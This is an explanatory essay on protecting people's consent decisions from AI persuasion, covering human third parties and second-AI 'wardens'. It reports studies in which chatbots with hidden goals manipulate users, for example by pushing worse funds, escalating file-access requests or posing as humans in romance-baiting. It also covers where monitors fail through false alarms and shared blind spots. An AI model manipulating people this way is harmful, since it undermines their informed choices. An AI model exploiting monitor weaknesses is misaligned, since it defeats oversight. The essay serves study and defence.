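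The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers again asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

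This is not reassuring when an AI is used to obtain consent to something irreversible, rather than only to change opinions. If a man agrees to donate a kidney and is no longer enthusiastic ten months later, the kidney has probably already been removed.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and sent them in under a second. The elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

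The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies that they went from roughly three claims to between four and five. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims generally moved opinion further, and the researchers think this explains much of the AI's lead.

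The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better, so the debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive on average. Still, the number of claims is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check them.

If a third party needs two minutes to check each claim, which is optimistic for anything medical, checking 37 claims would take 74 minutes. The median conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, which is enough time to check seven. Even the slowed AI's 12 claims would take 24 minutes to check.

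The third party can't rely on the listener to notice which claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up, and the answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A patient who looks confident and well informed after talking to an AI may therefore have come to believe many false things.

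But a third party doesn't have to check everything. If 7 of the 37 claims were false and she checked 7 at random, she would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim, which could be reason enough to stop and look harder. Random checks fail if the AI misleads by selection, for instance by telling a patient nine true benefits of an operation and none of the risks. A third party with a standard list of the risks could notice the omission without checking any of the claims.

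Finding errors may also change how people treat later advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser over five conversations. When the adviser was always wrong, people who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow its advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who did not. A third party could supply some of this feedback, but in many consent decisions nobody knows the right answer for certain, and most people decide about a given operation only once.

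### From opinions to consent

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers about public policy or about what to do with a pound, not people deciding whether to have surgery or confess to a crime. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which probably slowed them down. The researchers point out that an AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts. That is encouraging for a patient whose third party is a sister acting in her interest.

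Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a more realistic decision. Participants chose between two investment funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. One fund always left them worse off, though this was hard to see. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by 29 percentage points compared with no advice. The effect was just as large when participants were told that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

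Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people to the worse fund, but less effectively than the bank's chatbot, which cut the share of good choices by almost 14 percentage points more. Participants who reported working as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it.

A different donation experiment found no effect on behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT and others with another participant. Participants rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

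Nobody had told either kind of adviser to persuade, and both suggested giving about £36 on average when they named a sum. So the experiment provides little evidence about an AI with a goal. It does show that people can find an AI very convincing without changing what they do, and that ratings of AI advice are a poor measure of its influence.

An AI could probably out-persuade most people who might act as third parties, at least in writing. It is much less certain how large its advantage would be when someone has a lot to lose. In the phone calls in China, the AI was less persuasive than people were, though my guess is that today's voice systems would do better.

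### The pessimistic argument

One could conclude from all this that human third parties are useless against AI. The argument would go like this:

- Premise 1: AI out-persuades even the best human persuaders.
- Premise 2: A third party can protect someone from a persuader only by winning the argument.
- Premise 3: The third party hears the persuader too.
- Conclusion: The third party will either lose the argument or come round to the AI's side.

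There is good evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans in text conversations with strangers. There is much weaker support for the idea that a third party must win the argument to protect the person being asked to consent, or must listen to the AI.

A third party who is less persuasive than an AI can still reduce its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each persuader alone, never an AI and a human arguing with the same person, but suppose that opposing efforts simply cancel out. If an AI moved a patient 12.9 points towards agreeing and an ordinary person moved her 4.7 points back, she would end up 8.2 points closer to yes. With an elite debater instead of the ordinary person, she would end up 4.6 points closer. The ordinary person would have removed over a third of the AI's effect, and the debater nearly two thirds.

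Real arguments won't cancel out so neatly. The AI could answer the third party's objections, or the patient could get tired and agree with whoever spoke last. But some patients will be nearly undecided, and even a partial reduction in the AI's influence would change their decision. The experiments on allies and privacy also suggest that a third party can make refusal easier without offering any arguments.

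### Slowing the AI down

The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their pace, so a hospital or regulator could require any AI that seeks consent to write at a human pace. This would give the patient more time to think and the third party fewer claims to check.

Slowing the AI would not make most third parties its equal. The slowed AI moved opinion by about 9.7 points, the same as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world, while ordinary online workers moved it by 4.7. Most appropriate adults and patient advocates are presumably closer to the online workers.

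An AI that replies slowly can also persuade people by befriending them. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks before pushing a fake investment. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners, a human with six hours' training in the scammers' methods and an AI pretending to be human. The AI sent short messages with typing errors and waited before replying, sometimes for minutes. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent and the human 18 per cent.

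I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap, because with 22 participants it is about ten people against four, the partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university recruits, not experienced criminals. But the participants trusted the AI more on several measures and sent it most of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". A speed limit would do little to reduce this kind of influence, which does not depend on sending 300 words at once. An advocate who arrives for an hour at the end of such a week would be asking the person to doubt someone they have come to see as a friend.

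### Keeping the third party out of the conversation

A third party who argues with the AI may just give it more chances to persuade. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it gave more figures to support it. When they pressed harder, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to criticism, but the researchers' advice to check the output outside the chat is sensible for a third party too.

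There is some direct evidence that conversation itself adds to the AI's influence. Jones and colleagues found that live discussions were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer the AI recommended. A third party who sees only "the AI recommends the operation" should therefore be harder to win over than one who spends 15 minutes discussing it with the AI. Reading the full transcript probably falls in between, because it contains all the AI's claims but the AI can't respond to the reader's doubts.

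A third party who stays out of the conversation can't tell whether the AI lied, kept returning to the same fear or ignored three attempts to say no. She may still hear the AI's best arguments from the patient. A hospital could have one person watch the conversation for pressure and another decide whether the operation can go ahead, based on the medical records and a private talk with the patient. The second person would work roughly as a kidney donor's assessor does now, but nobody currently watches the donor's earlier conversations.

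The person who decides could also write down, before meeting the patient, what would make her refuse. For example, she might refuse to approve an operation if the patient can't name an alternative to it. It is harder to talk someone out of a rule like this than out of a general feeling that something is wrong, though the AI might have coached the patient to name an alternative.

### Pausing and refusing

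Someone who can pause a decision doesn't have to out-argue anyone that day. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, so a pause might let the persuasion wear off, but ten months is a very long time to wait for most decisions. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it would halve about every three and a half months and would still be about 12.3 points after a week's pause. Persuasion often fades faster at first, so a week might reduce the effect more than this, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure opinions between those two points.

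A short pause is more useful as time to do things, such as getting a second medical opinion. The 74 minutes of checking that were impossible during the conversation also fit easily into a week. As with a bank's hold on a payment, a pause works much better if the persuader can't contact the person during it.

A third party who can refuse gives more protection, because the AI then has to persuade two people instead of one. Suppose an AI can persuade the person to agree to something harmful 65 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate that *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports for a manipulative chatbot. Suppose it can also persuade the third party half the time. If the two decide independently, the chance that both agree is 0.65 × 0.5, or 32.5 per cent.

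The person's decision and the third party's may well not be independent. If the same arguments work on both, the third party will tend to approve when the person has given in. At worst, everything that convinces the third party also convinces the person, and both agree 50 per cent of the time. The second approval would then prevent fewer than a quarter of the harmful agreements instead of half.

| Chance that the AI persuades the third party | Both agree, if independent | Both agree, if the same arguments work on both |
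|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 13% | 20% |

The bottom row shows why the third party's persuadability matters so much. However similar she and the patient are, they can't both say yes more often than she does alone. Keeping her out of the conversation should make her harder to persuade and less likely to fall for the same arguments as the patient.

An AI that deals with the same few assessors in hundreds of cases could find an argument that works on one of them and reuse it whenever that assessor is present. Rotating the assessors would reduce this risk, but each would then have less experience.

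False alarms could also become more common, because a third party who knows that the AI is very persuasive may become suspicious of everything it recommends, including the treatment that would help.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which a human third party sits with someone while an AI tries to persuade them. All the claims above about how well a human would do are therefore inferred from experiments on other things.

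The study closest to this question used a second AI as the companion. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat better in a five-round text chat. For some participants, another AI called Yuu joined the chat as a fellow target of the persuasion. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, participants' intentions changed about 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than those of people with no companion. When Yuu gave in during the third round, participants became noticeably more accepting at that moment, but by the end their intentions were not reliably different from those of people with no companion.

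This is mildly encouraging, because Yuu reduced the persuader's effect only by expressing doubts and staying unconvinced. It also fits Solomon Asch's finding that an ally who changes sides stops helping. But Yuu was software, and the advice was good, so its doubts were a false alarm that made people less inclined to eat properly.

A proper test would need human volunteers as third parties and a choice with a known right answer, such as the one between Greubel and colleagues' two funds. The AI would promote the better fund to some participants and the worse one to others. Some participants would decide alone, some would have a volunteer who could only advise, and some would have a volunteer who could veto their choice. Half of the volunteers would read the AI's messages and half would not. The researchers could then count the bad choices that volunteers prevented, the good ones they blocked,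 and how often the AI persuaded the volunteers too.

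## Using a second AI as the third party

Researchers have already run much of this experiment using software instead of a volunteer. Wachowiak and colleagues had people make decisions with an AI assistant that sometimes tried to mislead them, and gave some of them a second AI, called a warden, to watch the conversation. A warden reads about as fast as the assistant writes, so it can keep up where a human volunteer would fall far behind.

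### How the warden works

The assistant sends the person a message. The warden then reads the conversation so far and either sends the person a private note or stays silent, and the person replies. Like most human third parties, the warden can only advise. It can't see the assistant's hidden reasoning or block or change what the assistant writes, and it never communicates with the assistant.

The warden in the human study was an ordinary commercial model with about a page of instructions. It was told to step in if it saw clear manipulation (such as guilt or false urgency), suspicious claims, growing pressure after the person had resisted, attempts to get round established procedures, or signs that the person was giving way. It was told to stay quiet if a request looked routine, the person was coping, or its concern was speculative. In each note, it rated the risk as medium or high and suggested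 one action. An appropriate adult gets much vaguer guidance on when to interrupt.

Each of the 120 participants had four conversations, and in two of them the assistant had a hidden goal.

| Decision | What the manipulative assistant wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |
| Which files a coding assistant may open | The person's whole home folder | 39 points |
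| Which strategy to pitch to a board | A bold plan that could well pay less | 38 points |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |

Overall, the manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. Some of these people would presumably have chosen badly without any AI, so manipulation did not cause the whole 65.4 per cent. But when the assistant was honest, adding the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points.

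### An AI that asks for permission

Of the four tasks, the file-access task most resembles a request for consent, because the AI asks for control over something that belongs to the person, who may not know what saying yes involves. Participants were setting up a simple website with a coding assistant. The manipulative version of the assistant made a series of small yes-or-no requests, working towards permission to read and change anything in the home folder, which holds the user's personal files. In one conversation, the warden told the participant that this "grants broad access to all your personal files" and that a website project did not need it.

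An honest assistant asked to read only the website's folder, to find an illustration and a short biography. The warden called this too broad as well, and suggested sharing the two files instead. Wachowiak and colleagues count this as a false alarm, though a cautious friend might have given the same advice. People who received such warnings typically uploaded the files or pasted in the text, so they lost little.

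False alarms did more harm in the hiring and investment tasks. The warden sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as steering. It also described honest advice to pick the fund with the best average return as possibly manipulative, which reinforced some people's existing nervousness about losses. A warden that looks for signs of pushing can confuse honest and dishonest advisers because both make recommendations.

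A second team found a smaller benefit. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried flattery, brand favouritism and similar tactics at ten fixed points. Some participants had a cartoon dog that barked when a second AI detected one of these tactics. People with warnings they could dismiss followed the chatbot's steering 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for people with no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of the group with dismissable warnings.

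People who had to type a reply to each warning before continuing still followed the steer 63 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than having no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so it is too early to say that forcing a reply is worse than letting people dismiss the warning.

### Why simulated people are poor stand-ins

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 conversations in which another AI played the person, across 14 scenarios. Manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden and 12.3 per cent with one. Honest assistants' success rate fell by 14.8 percentage points with a warden. A warden no more capable than the simulated person cut the manipulator's success rate to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8 per cent. If this holds for real people, a warden could give useful protection against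 a much more capable persuader.

This result may not hold for real people, because the simulated people behaved differently. They were harder to manipulate and, in most of the tasks that humans also did, followed the warden's advice far more closely. Each model also tended to make the same decision every time, while people's decisions vary.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek, then repeated the study with simulated patients. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and AI adviser, the simulated patients were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. The simulated results only weakly predicted those of real people. Simulations are a cheap way to compare one warden with another, but they can't show how many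 people a warden would protect.

### When a warden does more good than harm

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how many requests are manipulative. Let *p* be that share, and let *h* be how many times worse a successful manipulation is than a lost benefit. Going by the human study, in every 100 requests a warden prevents 35.0 × *p* successful manipulations and spoils 8.6 × (1 − *p*) good decisions. The good and the harm balance when

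*p* = 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0 × *h*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this is 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20 per cent. The study had only about 240 honest conversations, so the 8.6 points could easily be off by ten in either direction. The last column therefore shows the result if the true figure is twice as high.

| How much worse a successful manipulation is | Share of requests that must be manipulative | The same, if false alarms cost twice as much |
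|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% | 33% |
| 10 times | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 0.5% |

Most everyday use of AI probably falls below 20 per cent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found severe potential to distort what users believed, valued or did in fewer than one in a thousand, though the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Such distortion is not quite the same as manipulation, but if one request in a thousand were manipulative, a successful manipulation would have to be about 245 times as bad as a lost benefit for the warden to break even. That is plausible when someone's life savings are at stake, but not when they are choosing a restaurant.

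Some products may be much worse than the average chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies six tactics that companion apps use when a user says goodbye, including suggestions that leaving will hurt the companion. Even with an ordinary assistant, a warden could stay off during small talk and switch on when the AI asks for money, a signature, access to files or agreement to an operation, since mistakes on those requests do the most harm.

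A warden that is always on can also tire people. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 people used a browser tool that checked their everyday chats for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the week when people could see the warnings, the tool flagged 44 per cent of the chatbot's replies, and users rated as unhelpful a third of the warnings they assessed. Nearly everyone said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but they questioned or checked only 10.8 per cent of flagged replies, not significantly more than the 8.7 per cent in the previous week, when the warnings were hidden.

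Poonsiriwong and colleagues found almost the reverse. Warnings that people could dismiss changed their decisions, but people did not report noticing more manipulation. Surveys that ask people whether they noticed manipulation are therefore a poor way to judge a warden.

### Swapping one persuader for another

People who follow a warden's advice without understanding it may only have changed which AI they obey. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and its false alarms show that it could talk people out of good decisions. In the simulations, full warnings reduced manipulation by 23 points more than a fixed notice that the conversation was risky, so the warden's arguments seem to matter, at least to other AIs.

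A warden doesn't need to persuade as much as an assistant does. It has no particular candidate or fund to promote, and it can point to the suspicious sentence and let the person judge. The note about the home folder mostly explained what the permission would allow, but one note in the investment task told a participant to stick to their calculations. That recommendation was good, but a warden with a hidden goal of its own could write a very similar one. Designers could limit wardens to describing the request, quoting the suspicious passage and suggesting a question to ask.

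It also matters who runs the warden. As with a human third party, its independence depends partly on who chooses it and who pays for it. A bank that supplies both the sales chatbot and the warden has a reason to make the warden raise few objections. Elangovan and colleagues' tool uses a checker from a different company by default, which is a sensible start.

The warden can also mislead people when it flags nothing. One participant in Elangovan and colleagues' study felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". If the warden misses something, that person is worse off than if they had no warden and stayed suspicious.

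### Shared blind spots

In the human warden study, Google had made both the manipulator and the warden. A model may judge related models too leniently. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that AI judges were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own writing, and the earlier research it reviews is mixed. In one comparison of 20 AI judges, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Any favouritism is probably small, and using a warden from another company should remove most of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a watcher from Meta and a chatbot from OpenAI, and the warnings still worked.

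Shared mistakes are harder to avoid. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors when two different kinds of AI, including models from different companies, graded written work.

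A second warden adds less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. Suppose each warden misses 20 per cent of manipulative requests. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of these requests get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 20 per cent get past both, the same as with one warden.

Shared blind spots are probably less of a problem for detecting pressure than for catching factual errors. Attempts to induce guilt and repeated requests are visible in the text, and a warden can detect them without medical knowledge. But if the assistant and the warden have both learned the same false claim about an operation, the warden won't flag it. Giving the warden the hospital's list of risks would help, because it could then check the conversation against the list instead of relying on its training.

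### Reading private conversations

A warden has to read what people tell a chatbot, and about three-quarters of Elangovan and colleagues' participants regularly asked chatbots for personal or life advice. During the study, the tool sent their chats to a second AI company, so being protected meant sharing their secrets with one more organisation. A stored copy could be dangerous for a suspect or someone planning to leave a violent partner. Conversations with an appropriate adult have no legal privilege, and a software company's records are unlikely to get better protection.

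Running the warden on the person's own device would avoid most of this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' prototype ran on a server, but they chose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that later versions could run on the device. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop, was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone. Privacy therefore seems the easiest of these objections to meet, although a controlling relative who has the laptop could still read the warnings.

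A persuader may also adapt to being watched, so a warden that works well today could become less effective.

### AI tools that explain consent

Hospitals have mostly tried using AI to explain treatment, not to guard against manipulation. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025, only five of which tested AI in the consent process itself. The review counts three randomised trials, though its table lists four. In one, doctors thought men considering a vasectomy understood more after using an AI tool, and consultations were about three minutes shorter. In another, patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious. People knew which help they had received, so expectation may explain some of the benefit.

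A larger trial in Shanghai randomised 268 men awaiting prostate surgery. According to The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*, those who also received AI answers to their questions had a median anxiety score of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for the others. Their doctors spent 10.8 minutes talking to them, compared with 19.4 minutes for the others.

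These results are good for a busy hospital, but they don't show that consent improved. A frightened patient may have good reason to be, and a shorter talk gives the doctor less time to notice that the patient doesn't want the operation. The hospital also supplies the AI, which makes it closer to a better leaflet than to an independent third party. A trial of whether the AI protects patients would have to include some who ought to refuse and count how many did.

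Simpler wording can help patients understand a consent form, but it may also weaken the explanation of risks. AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports that Turkish patients scored 82.9 per cent for comprehension after reading forms written by ChatGPT and 77.3 per cent after reading standard ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which AI editing made the text easier to read, but reviewers thought the edited version described the risks less well.

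In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) tried to build something more neutral for medical research. Their chatbot answers questions from a study's approved consent documents and is meant to refuse any question whose answer could sway the decision, such as a request for advice on whether to join. It refused 97 of 100 improper questions but answered only 69 per cent of 36 legitimate ones. GPT-4 with the consent form refused 90 of the improper questions and answered all the legitimate ones. GPT-4's balance may be better for a low-risk study, because a participant who can't get an answer about side effects is also badly served. Research staff rated RESPECT's answers, but no prospective participants used it. Its designers see it as a supplement to a human conversation.

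Patients seem to agree that a human should stay involved. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied AI support before hip replacements and found that patients still strongly preferred a doctor to lead the consent process.

### A human third party with an AI's help

A second AI could read the conversation for a human third party who takes no part in it. Suppose a chatbot has spent a week discussing an operation with a patient. The second AI could go through the transcript and give her advocate a one-page list of the claims that don't match the hospital's documents, the risks nobody mentioned, and each time the chatbot asked again after she said no. The advocate would then see the patient alone, without having to check dozens of claims by hand.

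A person working with a capable AI may still perform poorly, however. In Bean and colleagues' study, AI models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, which was worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

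The advocate's AI would avoid the first of these failures because it would have the whole transcript. The second could easily recur if the page listed 15 concerns of very different importance. Each concern should therefore come with the chatbot's exact words and the document that contradicts them. A hospital could also plant a known manipulation in occasional practice cases to see whether advocates notice it or just sign whatever the AI has approved.

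Police interviews would be an easy place to begin, because researchers have already marked where appropriate adults should have spoken. An AI could read the 27 transcripts that Farrugia and Gabbert analysed, and researchers could count how many of the roughly 200 missed interventions it caught and how often it objected to a fair question. If it did well, an AI might one day tell a nervous volunteer through an earpiece that the officer has just asked a leading question, though the volunteer would still need the confidence to say so.

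### What needs a person with legal standing

Explaining is the easiest of the four things a third party can do to hand over to an AI. An AI can repeat an explanation ten times without impatience, in the person's own language, and ask questions to find out what they have misunderstood. A human should be available for questions the AI refuses to answer or gets wrong.

An AI can also do much of the monitoring for pressure, as long as the pressure appears in the text. It won't see a husband standing behind the laptop or know about a phone call the night before, so someone has to meet the person in private. Under the rules for kidney donors, the assessor conducts that interview.

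An AI could do part of the work of speaking for someone. It could help the young asylum seeker who wrote notes for his advocate to read out, by turning his notes into speech or drafting a letter to his psychiatrist. But the law gives human advocates and appropriate adults rights that an AI doesn't have, such as seeing a patient in private or asking for a solicitor on a suspect's behalf. Police also can't meet their duty to call an appropriate adult by providing an AI instead. A person can face consequences for betraying the one they were supposed to protect, which gives the police or a hospital some reason to take them seriously and the patient some reason to trust them.

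Software can easily block an action. A computer can refuse to open the home folder until its owner confirms the request an hour later, and it needs no legal standing to do this because the owner can overrule it. Refusing a kidney donation is different. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 donors are under pressure, and an AI correctly flags 8 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the willing donors, producing about 50 false alarms. If each flag led to a refusal, about 50 patients could lose a kidney that someone freely wanted to give them. Giving each flagged donor a second interview would instead require about 58 interviews, and would leave the decision to a person whom the donor could question and a court could hold to account.
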